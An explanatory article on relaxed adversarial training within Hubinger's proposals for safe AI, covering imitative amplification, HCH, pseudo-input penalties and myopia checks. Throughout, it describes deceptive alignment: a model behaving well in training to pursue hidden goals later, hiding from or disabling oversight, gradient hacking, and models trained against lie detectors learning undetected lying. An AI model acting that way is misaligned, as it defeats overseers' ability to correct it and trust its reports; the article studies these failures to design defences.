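# Relaxed adversarial training in Hubinger's "11 proposals": the inner-alignment part of iterated amplification

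## The 2020 overview and the ideas it builds on

Relaxed adversarial training is a proposed method for keeping an advanced AI model from becoming deceptive during training. An overseer inspects the model and estimates how likely it is to behave catastrophically, and the training process adjusts the model to lower that estimate. The method does not specify what the model should learn to do, so a developer has to combine it with a second scheme that does.

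Five of the eleven proposals in Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* are such combinations. Hubinger was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He published the overview on 29 May 2020 on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. A paper version appeared on the preprint server arXiv that December.

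Several of the proposals already had good introductions, but Hubinger thought most of that literature focused on choosing the right training objective and neglected whether training would produce a model that pursued it. It also did not compare the proposals directly. He described how each of the eleven would address both problems and judged them all on the same four criteria. The descriptions are his own versions, and he warns that the people who invented or champion a proposal might not endorse them. He did not try to cover every proposal, and he ordered them for ease of teaching rather than by rank.

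All eleven proposals assume that advanced AI will come from machine learning much as it existed in 2020. Hubinger explained this assumption in a July 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*. He expected surprises, but because nobody knew what they would be, he thought it sensible to start from existing methods. Many of his colleagues at MIRI disagreed and thought that systems built this way were very unlikely to be safe.

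### Four criteria

In machine learning, engineers write down an objective, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until the model scores well on it. *Outer alignment* is the question of whether we would want a model that did perfectly on that objective. Hubinger thinks the answer is probably no for "STEM AI", a proposal to train a model purely on problems in science, engineering and mathematics. He expects that the best possible solver of such problems would have goals that bring it into conflict with people.

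*Inner alignment* is the question of whether training produces a model that is actually trying to meet the training objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example of failure. An agent is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in its training mazes is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. In a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, the agent may navigate expertly to the furniture. Hubinger sees this kind of weakness in the first of the eleven proposals, which uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to train cooperative agents and then has people check the result with transparency tools, methods for finding out what a model computes internally. He thinks this check could well catch an agent with a crude substitute goal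 like reaching red things, but doubts that it would catch one that was trying to fool the tools.

Of the other two criteria, *training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training method without losing that lead. Reinforcement learning in very complex environments could fail on this criterion alone, especially if the agent has to practise in the real world. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system could do the work people want advanced AI for. "Narrow reward modeling" might fail here because it confines an agent to one domain and makes it stop when it meets anything too unfamiliar. The extreme case is doing nothing, which is perfectly safe, but Hubinger calls it "equally unacceptable" because other people will go on building AI.

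Not everyone accepts the division into outer and inner alignment. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, reports on an essay in which the researcher Alex Turner argues against the strategy of writing our wishes into an objective and then getting an AI to care about nothing else. Turner holds that each step unnecessarily adds a serious difficulty or an assumption. The criticism partly applies to the overview, because a model could fail Hubinger's inner alignment test, by caring about something other than its training objective, and still be harmless.

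### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger is most concerned about deceptive alignment, a failure in which a model with other goals behaves well in training so that it can pursue those goals later. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. The training objective is to reach corner A, at the top left, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many runs as possible. The agent gets five runs, and the training algorithm can alter it only after each of the first two.

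Suppose the agent knows all this. If it goes to B on the first run, the algorithm corrects it and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A on the first two runs and then switches, it reaches B three times. Its best plan for reaching B therefore starts with two runs to A.

In those two runs, the agent behaves exactly as it would if its objective were A. The training algorithm therefore has no mistake to correct and puts hardly any pressure on the agent's actual objective, which can persist unchanged through any amount of further training. More training may even make matters worse by teaching the agent more precisely what earns a good score.

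Hubinger and colleagues doubt that developers could make training and deployment look the same, so that the agent never learned when it was safe to switch. A capable model might notice that it had left a simulator, that it had been running for longer than usual or had more memories to draw on, or that its engineers could no longer correct it. Removing every such difference would also rule out giving the system really new problems, which are much of the reason for building it. Even an agent that could not tell training from deployment would have reason to gamble. In the grid example, its best policy is to choose at random, heading for B somewhat more than half the time.

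None of this can happen unless three conditions hold. The model must have an objective that extends past the next parameter update, since otherwise it gains nothing by protecting that objective. It must understand, at least roughly, that training selects for a particular result and what that result is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually, because otherwise behaving well now would not help it later.

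How often training would meet those conditions was still a theoretical question in 2019 and 2020. Hubinger's most fundamental argument, in the Future of Life Institute interview, is that deceptive models do very well on the training objective, so we should expect a good training process to find them. A model that sincerely pursued the objective would also do well, but he gives further reasons to expect a deceptive one. One is that far more possible models would satisfy a training objective for ulterior reasons than for its own sake. He illustrates this with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, then a colleague at MIRI, in which God looks for people who will live by the Bible. Jesus does so because he wants what God wants, Martin Luther because he aims to find out what the Bible asks and do it, and Blaise Pascal because he hopes for heaven. Only one set of aims would make someone act as Jesus does,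 and only one would make someone act as Luther does, but people with almost any aims would act as Pascal does after learning about heaven and hell.

The counting argument shows that many of the models that score well are deceptive, but not that training selects from those models in proportion to their numbers. Hubinger calls this part of his reasoning speculation. The 2019 paper also notes that a training process that penalises wasted computation would tend to weed out a model that constantly watches for a chance to defect, because the watching uses computation. The grid example establishes a narrower point that is harder to dispute, which is that if a deceptive model arises, its behaviour in training will not reveal the deception.

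### Imitative amplification

Iterated amplification, the scheme Hubinger most often combines with relaxed adversarial training, addresses tasks for which people can neither demonstrate a good answer nor recognise one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transit system. A model trained to copy human judgements would inherit their faults, while training on actual results would take ten years for each new data point.

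Their answer, iterated amplification, is to let a person work with several copies of the model in training, and to train the model on what the team produces. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for the team: a human, H, answering questions with the help of the model, M. *Imitative amplification* consists of training M to imitate Amp(M), over and over. On the transit question, one round goes like this:

1. H receives the question "Which of these two designs is better?" and splits it up. H asks M which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what might go wrong with each.
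2. M answers these sub-questions one at a time.
3. H reads the answers, decides how much a cheaper line is worth in lost convenience or added risk, and writes a verdict. This is Amp(M)'s answer.
4. The training algorithm adjusts M so that, on seeing only the original question, M produces that verdict by itself.

The same thing happens with many other questions, including the sub-questions. H can split "Which costs less?", for example, into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. At first M's replies are noise and H works more or less alone, so M learns only the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can then use those answers to manage slightly harder questions, and M learns the answers to those too. M is always trained toward answers a little better than its own. The collaboration can be clumsy, as long as H and M together do better than M alone.

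The standard for a good transit system exists only in the way H puts the pieces together, and M is supposed to learn it along with the skill, without an outside score. Training M this way takes a great deal of human labour. To reduce it, Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict how H will split questions and combine answers, while Hubinger suggests using M in place of H on a share of the questions.

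Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five small algorithmic tasks. In one, the model sees a rule σ that reshuffles 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. The question can be split because applying σ 2*k* times is the same as applying it *k* times, then *k* more times. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training took tens of millions of solved questions. A hand-written program, rather than a person, did the splitting. The experiments show that the loop can be stable and efficient, but the researchers acknowledge that they don't show whether people can split up the messy questions the method is intended for.

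### HCH, the limit of perfect imitation

What would M become if the imitation were perfect at every round? Call the untrained model M₀. After one round, M₁ answers just as a human would with M₀ to consult. After two, M₂ answers as a human would who could consult humans who could consult M₀. In general,

Mₙ₊₁ = Amp(Mₙ),

and each round adds a layer of people on top. If every human asks three sub-questions, M₁₀ reproduces the combined work of 29,524 human consultations.

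The process reaches a fixed point when another round would not change M, so M = Amp(M). M then gives the same answers as a human who can consult M. Repeatedly replacing the consulted M with a human who can consult M gives an infinite tree of humans consulting humans. Paul Christiano named this tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

HCH appeals to Hubinger because it consists only of people, whose instructions we can choose. It gives imitative amplification a definite target, so the outer alignment question becomes a question about HCH. Whether such a tree of people would be safe or clever enough is a separate dispute.

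Hubinger notes, however, that reaching HCH would require M to predict perfectly on every possible input, which would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. A real M learns from a sample of questions and matches Amp(M) only roughly. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, accuracy fell slightly with each additional layer, because a correct answer at the top depends on several correct answers below. We also can't use the HCH limit to predict what M will do on questions unlike any in the sample.

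### What imitation leaves open

Five of the eleven proposals add relaxed adversarial training to a scheme of this kind. They are, as numbered in the forum post, imitative amplification (3), approval-based amplification (4), recursive reward modeling (8), amplification with an auxiliary reinforcement learning objective (10) and amplification alongside reinforcement learning (11). Hubinger said in the Future of Life Institute interview that he worked most on imitative amplification and was probably most optimistic about it.

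The reason for the addition is that nothing in the training procedure builds the tree of humans inside M. Christiano and colleagues point out that the finished model may reach its answers by a completely different route from the one H took. They count this as an advantage, because solving a problem piece by piece is often much less efficient than solving it whole. It also means that nobody has specified how M computes its answers. The training algorithm compares M's answers with Amp(M)'s on the questions it samples, and adjusts M when they differ.

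A model could pass that comparison for two very different reasons. It might work out what Amp(M) would answer and give that answer because its only aim is to match Amp(M). Or it might do the same because a mismatch would get it modified, which would interfere with its plans for later. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) starts from the more general danger that a model can perform well throughout training and still behave unacceptably on some input in deployment. Hubinger told his interviewer that imitative amplification is good in the limit if it yields models that are "really trying to predict HCH". Amplification supplies the target but cannot guarantee that the trained model is only trying to match it.

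## How relaxed adversarial training is added to imitative amplification

In February 2018 Paul Christiano described several ways to keep a powerful model from ever failing catastrophically, even in situations its training never covered. One was adversarial training, in which a second system, the adversary, searches for inputs that make the model behave catastrophically, and the training process corrects the model on those inputs. Christiano was more worried about a model that keeps acting competently toward a goal nobody intended than about a confused model that performs badly.

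*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* uses a calculation to show that a clean record in training is weak protection against rare failures. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably in all *n* of its training steps and will take *m* steps in deployment, each with the same unknown chance of failure. If every value of that chance seemed equally likely before training, the probability of at least one failure in deployment is *m*/(*m* + *n* + 1). After a million clean steps, the probability of a failure is about half over the next million steps and about 1 per cent over the next 10,000. The calculation assumes that deployment looks exactly like training, but a deceptive model would be searching for differences.

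An adversary searches directly for rare failures, but it will miss some. Christiano imagined a case in which finding the *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. Finding the thirtieth would then take 34 years, and the outside world is complicated enough to produce many failures that the search had no time to find. He therefore looked for ways to make the adversary's job easier. Developers could give it tools for reading the model's internals, let it alter the model's internal computation, or strengthen it by amplification. They could also count an attack as successful even if it only makes the model think in a way that could lead to catastrophe under other circumstances. The method is called relaxed adversarial training because these changes relax the adversary's task.

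### Pseudo-inputs

An example from Christiano shows why an adversary might need this help. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those two factors. The model could check a proposed pair with one multiplication, but in 2019 nobody could find the factors. An adversary might therefore understand the model perfectly and still be unable to write down an input that makes it misbehave. If someone later published the factors, the model could come across them in deployment and misbehave.

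Christiano's solution is to let the adversary describe an input instead of producing it. For example, the adversary can submit "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. Such a description is called a *pseudo-input*. Formally, it is a test, α, that every possible input *x* either passes or fails. Another pseudo-input is "The year is 2030". Dates are common in the web text that models learn from, so the date would be a simple way for a deceptive model to tell deployment from training.

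Hubinger added a harder case in 2019, a model that misbehaves when it sees a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. An adversary can prove that some input contains the factors of RSA-2048, because mathematicians know that the number is not prime. But nobody knew in 2019 whether the Riemann hypothesis had a proof, so the model would have passed if the adversary had to show that its trigger was possible.

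Descriptions can also make the adversary's job too easy. Christiano required that the adversary can easily find a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, if one exists, and that it is still easy enough for the model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input. "An input that contains X" is a fair challenge. A description that picks out whichever inputs would give the model murderous aims is unfair, because the description already includes the failure and no model could pass. In Christiano's version, somebody has to decide which descriptions are fair.

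### The imitation loss and the penalty

A loss is a number that the training algorithm tries to make smaller. In a 2019 forum comment, Hubinger wrote the loss for imitative amplification as

Imitation loss = Eₓ[ ‖M(*x*) − Amp(M)(*x*)‖ ],

where Eₓ means the average over questions *x* and the bars mean the distance between the two answers. If M always answers as the human with M's help would, the loss is zero.

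Relaxed adversarial training adds a penalty for unacceptable behaviour, which does not include honest mistakes or failing to do anything interesting. In the first version of the penalty, Amp(M) proposes a pseudo-input on which M is especially likely to do something unacceptable, then judges whether M is unacceptable on it. The penalty is 1 if Amp(M) judges M unacceptable and 0 otherwise. Amp(M) therefore serves as the adversary, the judge and the target that M imitates.

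Hubinger preferred a second version, which replaces the verdict with two probabilities:

Penalty = P(α(*x*)) × P(M behaves unacceptably on *x*, given α(*x*)).

Here *x* is an input that M receives in deployment and α is the adversary's description. The first factor is the chance that *x* fits α, and the second is the chance that M behaves unacceptably on *x* if *x* fits α. Amp(M) estimates both chances.

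This version gives more weight to situations that are more likely to arise. It also makes ruling out unfair descriptions less important. The adversary may propose "an input that would make M kill everyone", but if Amp(M) estimates that M will almost never receive such an input, the penalty stays close to zero.

The second probability is hard to estimate because Amp(M) can't test M on inputs that nobody knows how to produce. Hubinger hopes such tests won't be necessary, since a trigger affects M only if M can detect it, and Amp(M), as a human with M's help, should know about any trigger that M can detect. Assigning probabilities to mathematical statements is also technically difficult, because they are already either true or false. Hubinger suggests instead asking Amp(M) how much it would pay for a contract that returns a dollar if the trigger occurs and M misbehaves, with a full refund if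 the trigger never occurs.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose M has two triggers, the date 2030 and the factors of RSA-2048.

| Trigger | Chance that an input contains it | Chance that M then behaves unacceptably | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year is 2030 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Factors of RSA-2048 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |

The best adversary chooses the date, which has the larger product, so the penalty is 0.002. An adversary that looked only for the situation in which M is most likely to misbehave would choose the factors instead.

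If no input ever contains both triggers and M has no other triggers, the true risk per input is 0.002 + 0.0009 = 0.0029. The penalty is smaller because it includes only the failures that fit the chosen description. Even with a perfect search and accurate probabilities, the penalty is a lower bound on the risk.

The adversary could close this gap with a broader description, "an input that is dated 2030 or contains the factors". It could even submit "an input on which M behaves unacceptably", which covers every failure. Amp(M) would then have to estimate M's total risk with no help from the adversary in locating failures. Hubinger gives two reasons for keeping a real adversary. Developers can restrict it to descriptions that are easy to check, and they can train it separately, rewarding it for finding failures that convince the judge.

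In the 2020 overview, Hubinger proposes to train M jointly on the imitation loss and on lowering the probability of catastrophe as Amp(M) assesses it. He does not give the two parts any weights. Suppose developers multiply the penalty by 50:

Total loss = imitation loss + 50 × penalty.

If the penalty's weight is 50, a model with an imitation loss of 0.10 and a penalty of 0.002 scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A second model with an imitation loss of 0.12 and a penalty of 0.0005 scores 0.12 + 0.025 = 0.145. Training would favour the second model, although its answers are further from Amp(M)'s. With any weight below about 13, training would favour the first. The weight sets how much accuracy the developers will give up for a given reduction in estimated risk, and the theory doesn't specify its value.

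### When the overseer depends on the model

The penalty is only as trustworthy as Amp(M), which includes M. If M is deceptive, the human is relying on M's help to find that out. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem. Whether an honest Amp(M) could recognise a dangerous model is a separate question.

Hubinger's answer in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* starts by requiring oversight to work only on the models that training passes through, rather than on every conceivable model. If oversight always catches faults early, training never reaches the models that could corrupt it. Developers can therefore use an earlier copy of the model, which they already trust, to help the human inspect later ones.

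Let Mᵢ be the trusted copy, saved at training step *i*, and let *r* be the smallest number of further steps after which a model could deceive Amp(Mᵢ) about whether it is acceptable. Amp(Mᵢ) must therefore inspect the model by step *i* + *r* − 1. Suppose the trusted copy dates from step 5,000 and *r* is 1,000. At step 5,999, Amp(M₅₀₀₀) inspects the current model. If it finds a fault, it inspects a model from about halfway, near step 5,500. If that one is sound, the fault entered later, so it next inspects a model near step 5,750. About ten inspections are enough to find the first faulty model among the 999. The developers then return to the model just before it and retrain from there in a way that avoids the fault.

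M may well go wrong long before *r* steps have passed, but the scheme requires only that it cannot yet hide this from the trusted overseer. The developers still need a safe estimate of *r*, and binary search works only if a fault persists once it appears.

The plan also depends on models changing gradually, which the cryptographer Wei Dai questioned in a 2019 exchange with Hubinger. Hubinger answered that he would be fairly surprised if future methods were not smooth enough for an amplified earlier model to oversee the current one. Dai was less sure, replying that people can sometimes improve things in leaps, so a future algorithm might too. For example, it might recognise where training was heading and jump straight there. Dai had also noted that in the first rounds of amplification, the model and the overseer are both so limited that even a moderately smart training process could be smarter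 than either. For that stage, Hubinger relied on the human having tools good enough to understand simple models without a model's help.

Neither of them had evidence about whether, under future training methods, a single update could turn a harmless model into a capable deceiver. If it could, an older copy might be no match for the updated model, even if the older copy was entirely trustworthy.

### A penalty or a constraint

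In the same exchange, Dai worried that the training process, given enough computing power, would eventually find every way of fooling the overseer. Hubinger had suggested making oversight a constraint instead of a penalty, so that training would search for the best imitator among the models the overseer accepts. In the example above, a model could then no longer make up for a higher risk with better imitation.

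Dai asked what would supply the reward if oversight was only a constraint. Hubinger answered that the imitation loss would, by pushing M toward Amp(M)'s answers, while oversight checks that M is transparent and doing what it should. Dai found this more hopeful, because training could then exploit flaws only in the oversight. But Dai believed that Christiano planned to use reinforcement learning for the answers as well, rewarding M when an evaluator liked them. M could then learn to exploit flaws in the evaluator, and an oversight constraint would not solve that problem. Hubinger thought the constraint would still help, since an overseer who could see inside M might notice that M was tricking the evaluator.

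He nevertheless decided against a constraint. First, he expected transparency to be so hard to achieve that training would have to push strongly for it. A penalty does this, because the training algorithm can compute which small changes to M would lower the penalty. Second, he thought a constraint would do little to prevent gaming. Even if training never rewarded M for fooling the overseer, M might do so to pursue goals of its own.

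Hubinger wanted a property that would stop a model from ever trying. He named two candidates. Corrigibility is a willingness to accept correction, and myopia means choosing each answer by a fixed standard without regard to its later consequences. He had written about corrigibility in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019). The second reason matters more for deceptive alignment, where the motive to fool the overseer comes from the model's own goals. It also counts against relying on a penalty alone, since a penalty does not remove that motive from a model that already has it.

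### Latent adversarial training

Researchers have since tested one of Christiano's relaxations, letting the adversary alter the model's internal computation. Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed this as a form of relaxed adversarial training. The adversary changes some of the model's activations, the numbers that its artificial neurons pass on, and the model learns to behave well regardless. The adversary could expose the RSA-2048 model without knowing the factors, by finding the change in activations that they would cause. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, planted hidden triggers in image and text models and then trained them on data without the triggers. Attacking activations usually removed the triggers better than attacking inputs did, but in some runs it entrenched them in a text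 generator. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed the attacks at specific harmful behaviour. In five language models with planted triggers, ordinary fine-tuning did little, while adding the attacks largely removed the harmful responses in every case. The researchers did not need to know the triggers, only roughly what the harmful responses looked like. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examined how the method changes a model's internal representation of refusing a request. The 2024 results are encouraging evidence that an adversary can work without producing the trigger, but the language models in both papers had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and people had planted the triggers. The method also uses a fixed loss function in place of an amplified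 overseer. Its attacks are changes to activations, with no description in words, so they give Amp(M) no pseudo-input whose likelihood in deployment it could estimate.

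## Inner alignment and the dependence on transparency tools

Hubinger begins his case for relaxed adversarial training by comparing it with *intermittent oversight*, which he combines with imitative amplification in the second of his eleven proposals. Under intermittent oversight, Amp(M) inspects M whenever the developers update the model that M is learning to imitate, but they don't train M on the result. Relaxed adversarial training uses the same inspection to train M.

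M could become deceptive while it trains between inspections. A deceptive model has a reason to disguise its own workings, so the next inspection may not detect the deception. Hubinger adds that the danger is greater if M can do gradient hacking, which means influencing how the training algorithm changes it. Training on the oversight signal could prevent deception from forming by pushing M away from it throughout training.

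Relaxed adversarial training works only if the overseer recognises the early signs of deception. If Amp(M)'s estimate stays flat until M is fully deceptive, the training algorithm can't find a small change to M that would lower the penalty before that point, and afterwards M is already hiding its deception. Hubinger wrote in a forum comment that anyone who has to judge whether an arbitrary finished model is deceptive has already lost.

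Under intermittent oversight, the overseer has an advantage because it is always at least as strong as the model M is learning to imitate. But M can become stronger than that model by finding a more compact way to do the same work, and Hubinger thinks the method would use too many resources without such compression. Even an overseer stronger than M could fail if deception is easier to hide than to find. He expects the relative difficulty to depend heavily on the overseer's transparency tools.

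### Four conditions for oversight

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* breaks the overseer's task into four conditions, leaving aside the recursion problem. If ε is the highest risk of unacceptable behaviour that the developers will tolerate, the conditions are:

1. When Amp(M) estimates that a model's risk is below ε, the risk really is below ε.
2. For every model whose risk is above ε, some pseudo-input would convince Amp(M) of that.
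3. The adversary can find this pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
4. Training can find, without too much difficulty, a good model that can convince Amp(M) that its risk is below ε.

To make correct low estimates, Amp(M) has to know which actions are unacceptable and what situations M will encounter in deployment. Hubinger hopes that unacceptable actions are distinct enough from acceptable ones for a model to learn the difference. Predicting deployment is harder and may be dangerous. Amp(M) draws on M's knowledge, and a model with more information about how deployment differs from training can better choose when to behave unacceptably. But Amp(M) can remain unsure about most pseudo-inputs, as long as it can still lower its overall estimate.

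Finding bad models is easier if Amp(M) is highly uncertain by default. Suppose, for illustration, that it assigns a 10 per cent risk to any model it can't read, and that ε is 0.1 per cent. An opaque bad model then fails the check even if nobody discovers what would trigger its bad behaviour. The adversary only has to suggest a plausible failure that the inspection hasn't ruled out. The bad model would pass only if Amp(M) lowered its risk estimate, which it should do only when a model is transparent enough that Amp(M) would have noticed a fault.

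Because of default uncertainty, a good model also starts at 10 per cent and has to bring the estimate down to 0.1 per cent. An overseer that distrusted every model would satisfy the first three conditions and approve nothing. This is why Hubinger calls the existence of a good model that can show it is good the most critical condition. He expects such a model to try to be transparent, which should help but might not be enough. If some method could make models transparent enough without making them much harder to find or less capable, he thinks the proposal would mostly work. Otherwise he thinks it is unlikely to work.

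A commenter on *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* questioned whether the adversary could find the right pseudo-inputs, since thinking up a situation is usually harder than recognising it, and M only has to recognise its trigger when it arrives. If M is already planning to misbehave, it must have thought of the trigger, and inspecting a sufficiently transparent M would reveal it. But M may not have a plan yet. One such case is what Hubinger calls *suboptimality alignment*: M behaves well only because of a defect or gap in its reasoning, and would become deceptive if it had more information or more time to think. The overseer then has to establish both what M is doing now and how it would behave in any situation it might meet.

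### Three routes to transparency

Hubinger concludes that the overseer, Amp(M), must know more about M than M does. It would help the overseer to know which facts M relies on without stating them, what most affects M's decisions, and how M would behave on inputs that nobody can produce. If M searches for good actions, the overseer also needs to know what objective guides the search.

Hubinger describes three ways to get this knowledge. Developers can inspect the trained model with transparency tools, reward it during training for being easy to understand, or design its architecture to be more transparent. He thought some combination would probably be necessary. For example, developers might build M with separate parts for its knowledge of the world, its search procedure and its objective. They would then inspect M to check that each part does only its own job, and train it to pass that inspection.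 Amp(M) could read the objective directly, and would only have to check that the other parts don't favour any particular values.

Rohin Shah, who reviewed the post for an alignment research newsletter, was somewhat sceptical of this plan. He guessed that a system can think intelligently in many ways that don't divide neatly into such parts, but he dropped this from the newsletter because he couldn't state his objection clearly. *Transparency Trichotomy* (2021) compares the three routes partly by how easily each would scale to larger models, which depends among other things on how much human judgement it needs.

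In 2018 Christiano gave a reason for optimism about inspection. Training can make part of a model intelligent only if that part does something during training, so a model that causes harm competently must use machinery that was already running on the training data, although under different conditions. Inspectors could look for that machinery in the model's ordinary behaviour without imagining every future situation. He cautioned that this reasoning was subtle and easy to get wrong.

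### Checking for myopia instead of deception

Hubinger doubted that an overseer could detect deceptive thinking directly and early enough, so he proposed that it check for myopia instead. The 2020 overview uses closeness to HCH as its example of a fixed standard for M's answers. When asked about the two transit designs, a myopic M gives the verdict it predicts HCH would give, while a non-myopic M might choose its verdict for the effect on its own later training.

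Because a myopic model does not optimize for later gains, M would have to stop being myopic before it could become deceptive. An overseer that detected the loss of myopia could keep M from becoming deceptive.

In his 2019 essay on corrigibility, Hubinger explains why he wanted a property of M's internal workings. An overseer could verify such a property by looking inside M, whereas verifying a claim about M's behaviour would require testing every input. He describes myopia as a restriction that keeps M's search from considering anything beyond the current question. Such restrictions may be fairly common. For example, an ordinary agent revises its beliefs to fit the world and doesn't try to make them true by changing the world.

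Two objections to the 2020 overview led Hubinger back to myopia. One commenter described a possible cascade of deception. If the model at stage *t* realises that its goals differ from the human's and decides to hide this, the human would ask the previous model, from stage *t* − 1, to help inspect it. While helping, the previous model could have the same realisation and make the same decision. Hubinger agreed that this would be a problem. The overseer would have to catch the later model before its realisation, while it is still suboptimality aligned, and he conceded that this could be quite difficult. Verifying myopia might make this possible, since a myopic model should never conclude that deception is a good strategy.

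Another commenter asked whether a model might act to simplify or remove the checks that it would later help to carry out. Hubinger answered that a human would still be involved and that developers should use the model that M is imitating, rather than M itself, for the oversight. But he relied mainly on the myopia check, because a myopic model would never pursue such a plan.

Alex Turner thought myopia had "the wrong shape" for the problem. He traced deceptive alignment to a model's incentive to gain power, and suggested checking that the model penalises itself for becoming more able to achieve its objective. He expected this to reduce capability less than myopia would. Hubinger replied that Turner's idea might suit systems that learn human values, but that myopia makes imitative amplification more capable. A non-myopic M would have an incentive to make the human in Amp(M) easier to predict,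 perhaps by returning blank answers to sub-questions. A myopic M would only try to match the human's answer, and so come closer to HCH.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, worried that a very fast system that optimized only for the next second would still consume all the world's resources in the first half-second if that helped it in the second half. He preferred to give systems goals that match ours. His example is a weaker objection to the 2020 definition, which sets a standard for the answer instead of a time limit, but it would still apply if seizing resources helped M calculate a closer match to HCH.

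Even if M is myopic, it could settle on a non-myopic procedure when it searches for a way to answer a question. Hubinger suggested that the overseer also verify that M's search accepts only myopic procedures.

Nobody knew how to carry out any of these checks. When a commenter asked whether an algorithm could test for myopia or a person would have to judge it from the output of transparency tools, Hubinger said this was still unknown. He guessed that myopia would be easier to verify than the absence of deception, but researchers would first need better tools, a better understanding of the algorithms that models learn, and definitions of myopia that made sense for those algorithms.

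### Overfitting the oversight signal

Even a good check may stop working once developers train on it. Christiano warned in 2018 that many rounds of selection might leave only the failures that people can't understand. He would train on the results of transparency tools only if he had a great deal of faith in them. In his view, developers with any doubts who discovered a potential catastrophe should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

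A commenter on *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* made a similar objection using Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable when people make it a target. Training a model to pass the check may make it acceptable. If it doesn't, the training makes the model's bad behaviour harder to detect, and the developers have in effect trained it to be deceptive.

Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the check only has to work before M becomes deceptive. Until then, M isn't optimizing against it. The remaining danger is ordinary overfitting, in which training finds a model that passes the check without having the property the check is meant to measure. He thought this was solvable, and hoped that using an easily verified property such as myopia would solve it.

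His reply rules out an intelligent opponent, but training can still favour a model that only appears myopic, even if the model does not intend to mislead. That model could later become deceptive and keep passing the check. The reply therefore depends on how much training pressure the check can withstand.

### Experiments with lie detectors

Cundy and Gleave (2025) provide some evidence on this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built a set of about 65,000 examples, each with some background, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The researchers trained a simple detector on 5 per cent of the examples to recognise lies from a language model's activations.

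They then simulated cheap reviewers who, about 73 per cent of the time, preferred an undetected lie to the truth. Whenever the detector flagged an answer, a more reliable reviewer took over. The researchers used the resulting preferences to train a language model, usually one with 8 billion parameters. Undetected lies always earned the highest reward, so training encouraged the model to lie this way.

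The results depended on the training method. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and training makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. In DPO, the model learns from a fixed set of answer pairs.

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught in the training data | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
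| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, honesty collapsed abruptly once the detector caught fewer than about three-quarters of the lies, and more than 85 per cent of the trained model's answers were then deceptive. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting version, which was already fairly honest, helped. With a detector that caught around 70 per cent of lies, the rate of lying fell towards zero as the researchers strengthened this penalty.

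Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90 per cent of lies, training methods with little exploration, a strong penalty for departing from a trusted honest model, and a separate monitor that is not used in training. They doubt that developers of the most advanced models could use such a strong penalty, because training for reasoning models uses weaker and weaker ones.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment on models with up to 405 billion parameters. With a detector that caught 99 per cent of the lies in the training data, the share of answers that were both deceptive and undetected fell from 34 per cent in the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) to 14 per cent in the largest. The trend suggests that oversight works better on larger models. But 14 per cent is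 far more than the detector's 1 per cent miss rate would suggest, so a detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how honest the trained model will be.

The detectors' false-alarm rates also depended on their training data. At a setting that caught 90 per cent of lies, a detector trained on the same kind of conversation wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of honest answers from a Llama model and 1.9 per cent from a Qwen model. Detectors trained on other datasets wrongly flagged between 3.7 and 14 per cent for Llama, and between 43 and 67 per cent for Qwen. A false alarm in these experiments mainly wastes a reviewer's time, but in relaxed adversarial training it would threaten Hubinger's most critical condition, because an overseer that keeps flagging a good model can't confirm that the model is good.

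*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) examined the question in a more realistic coding task, where training against a detector could also produce either an honest or a deceptive model.

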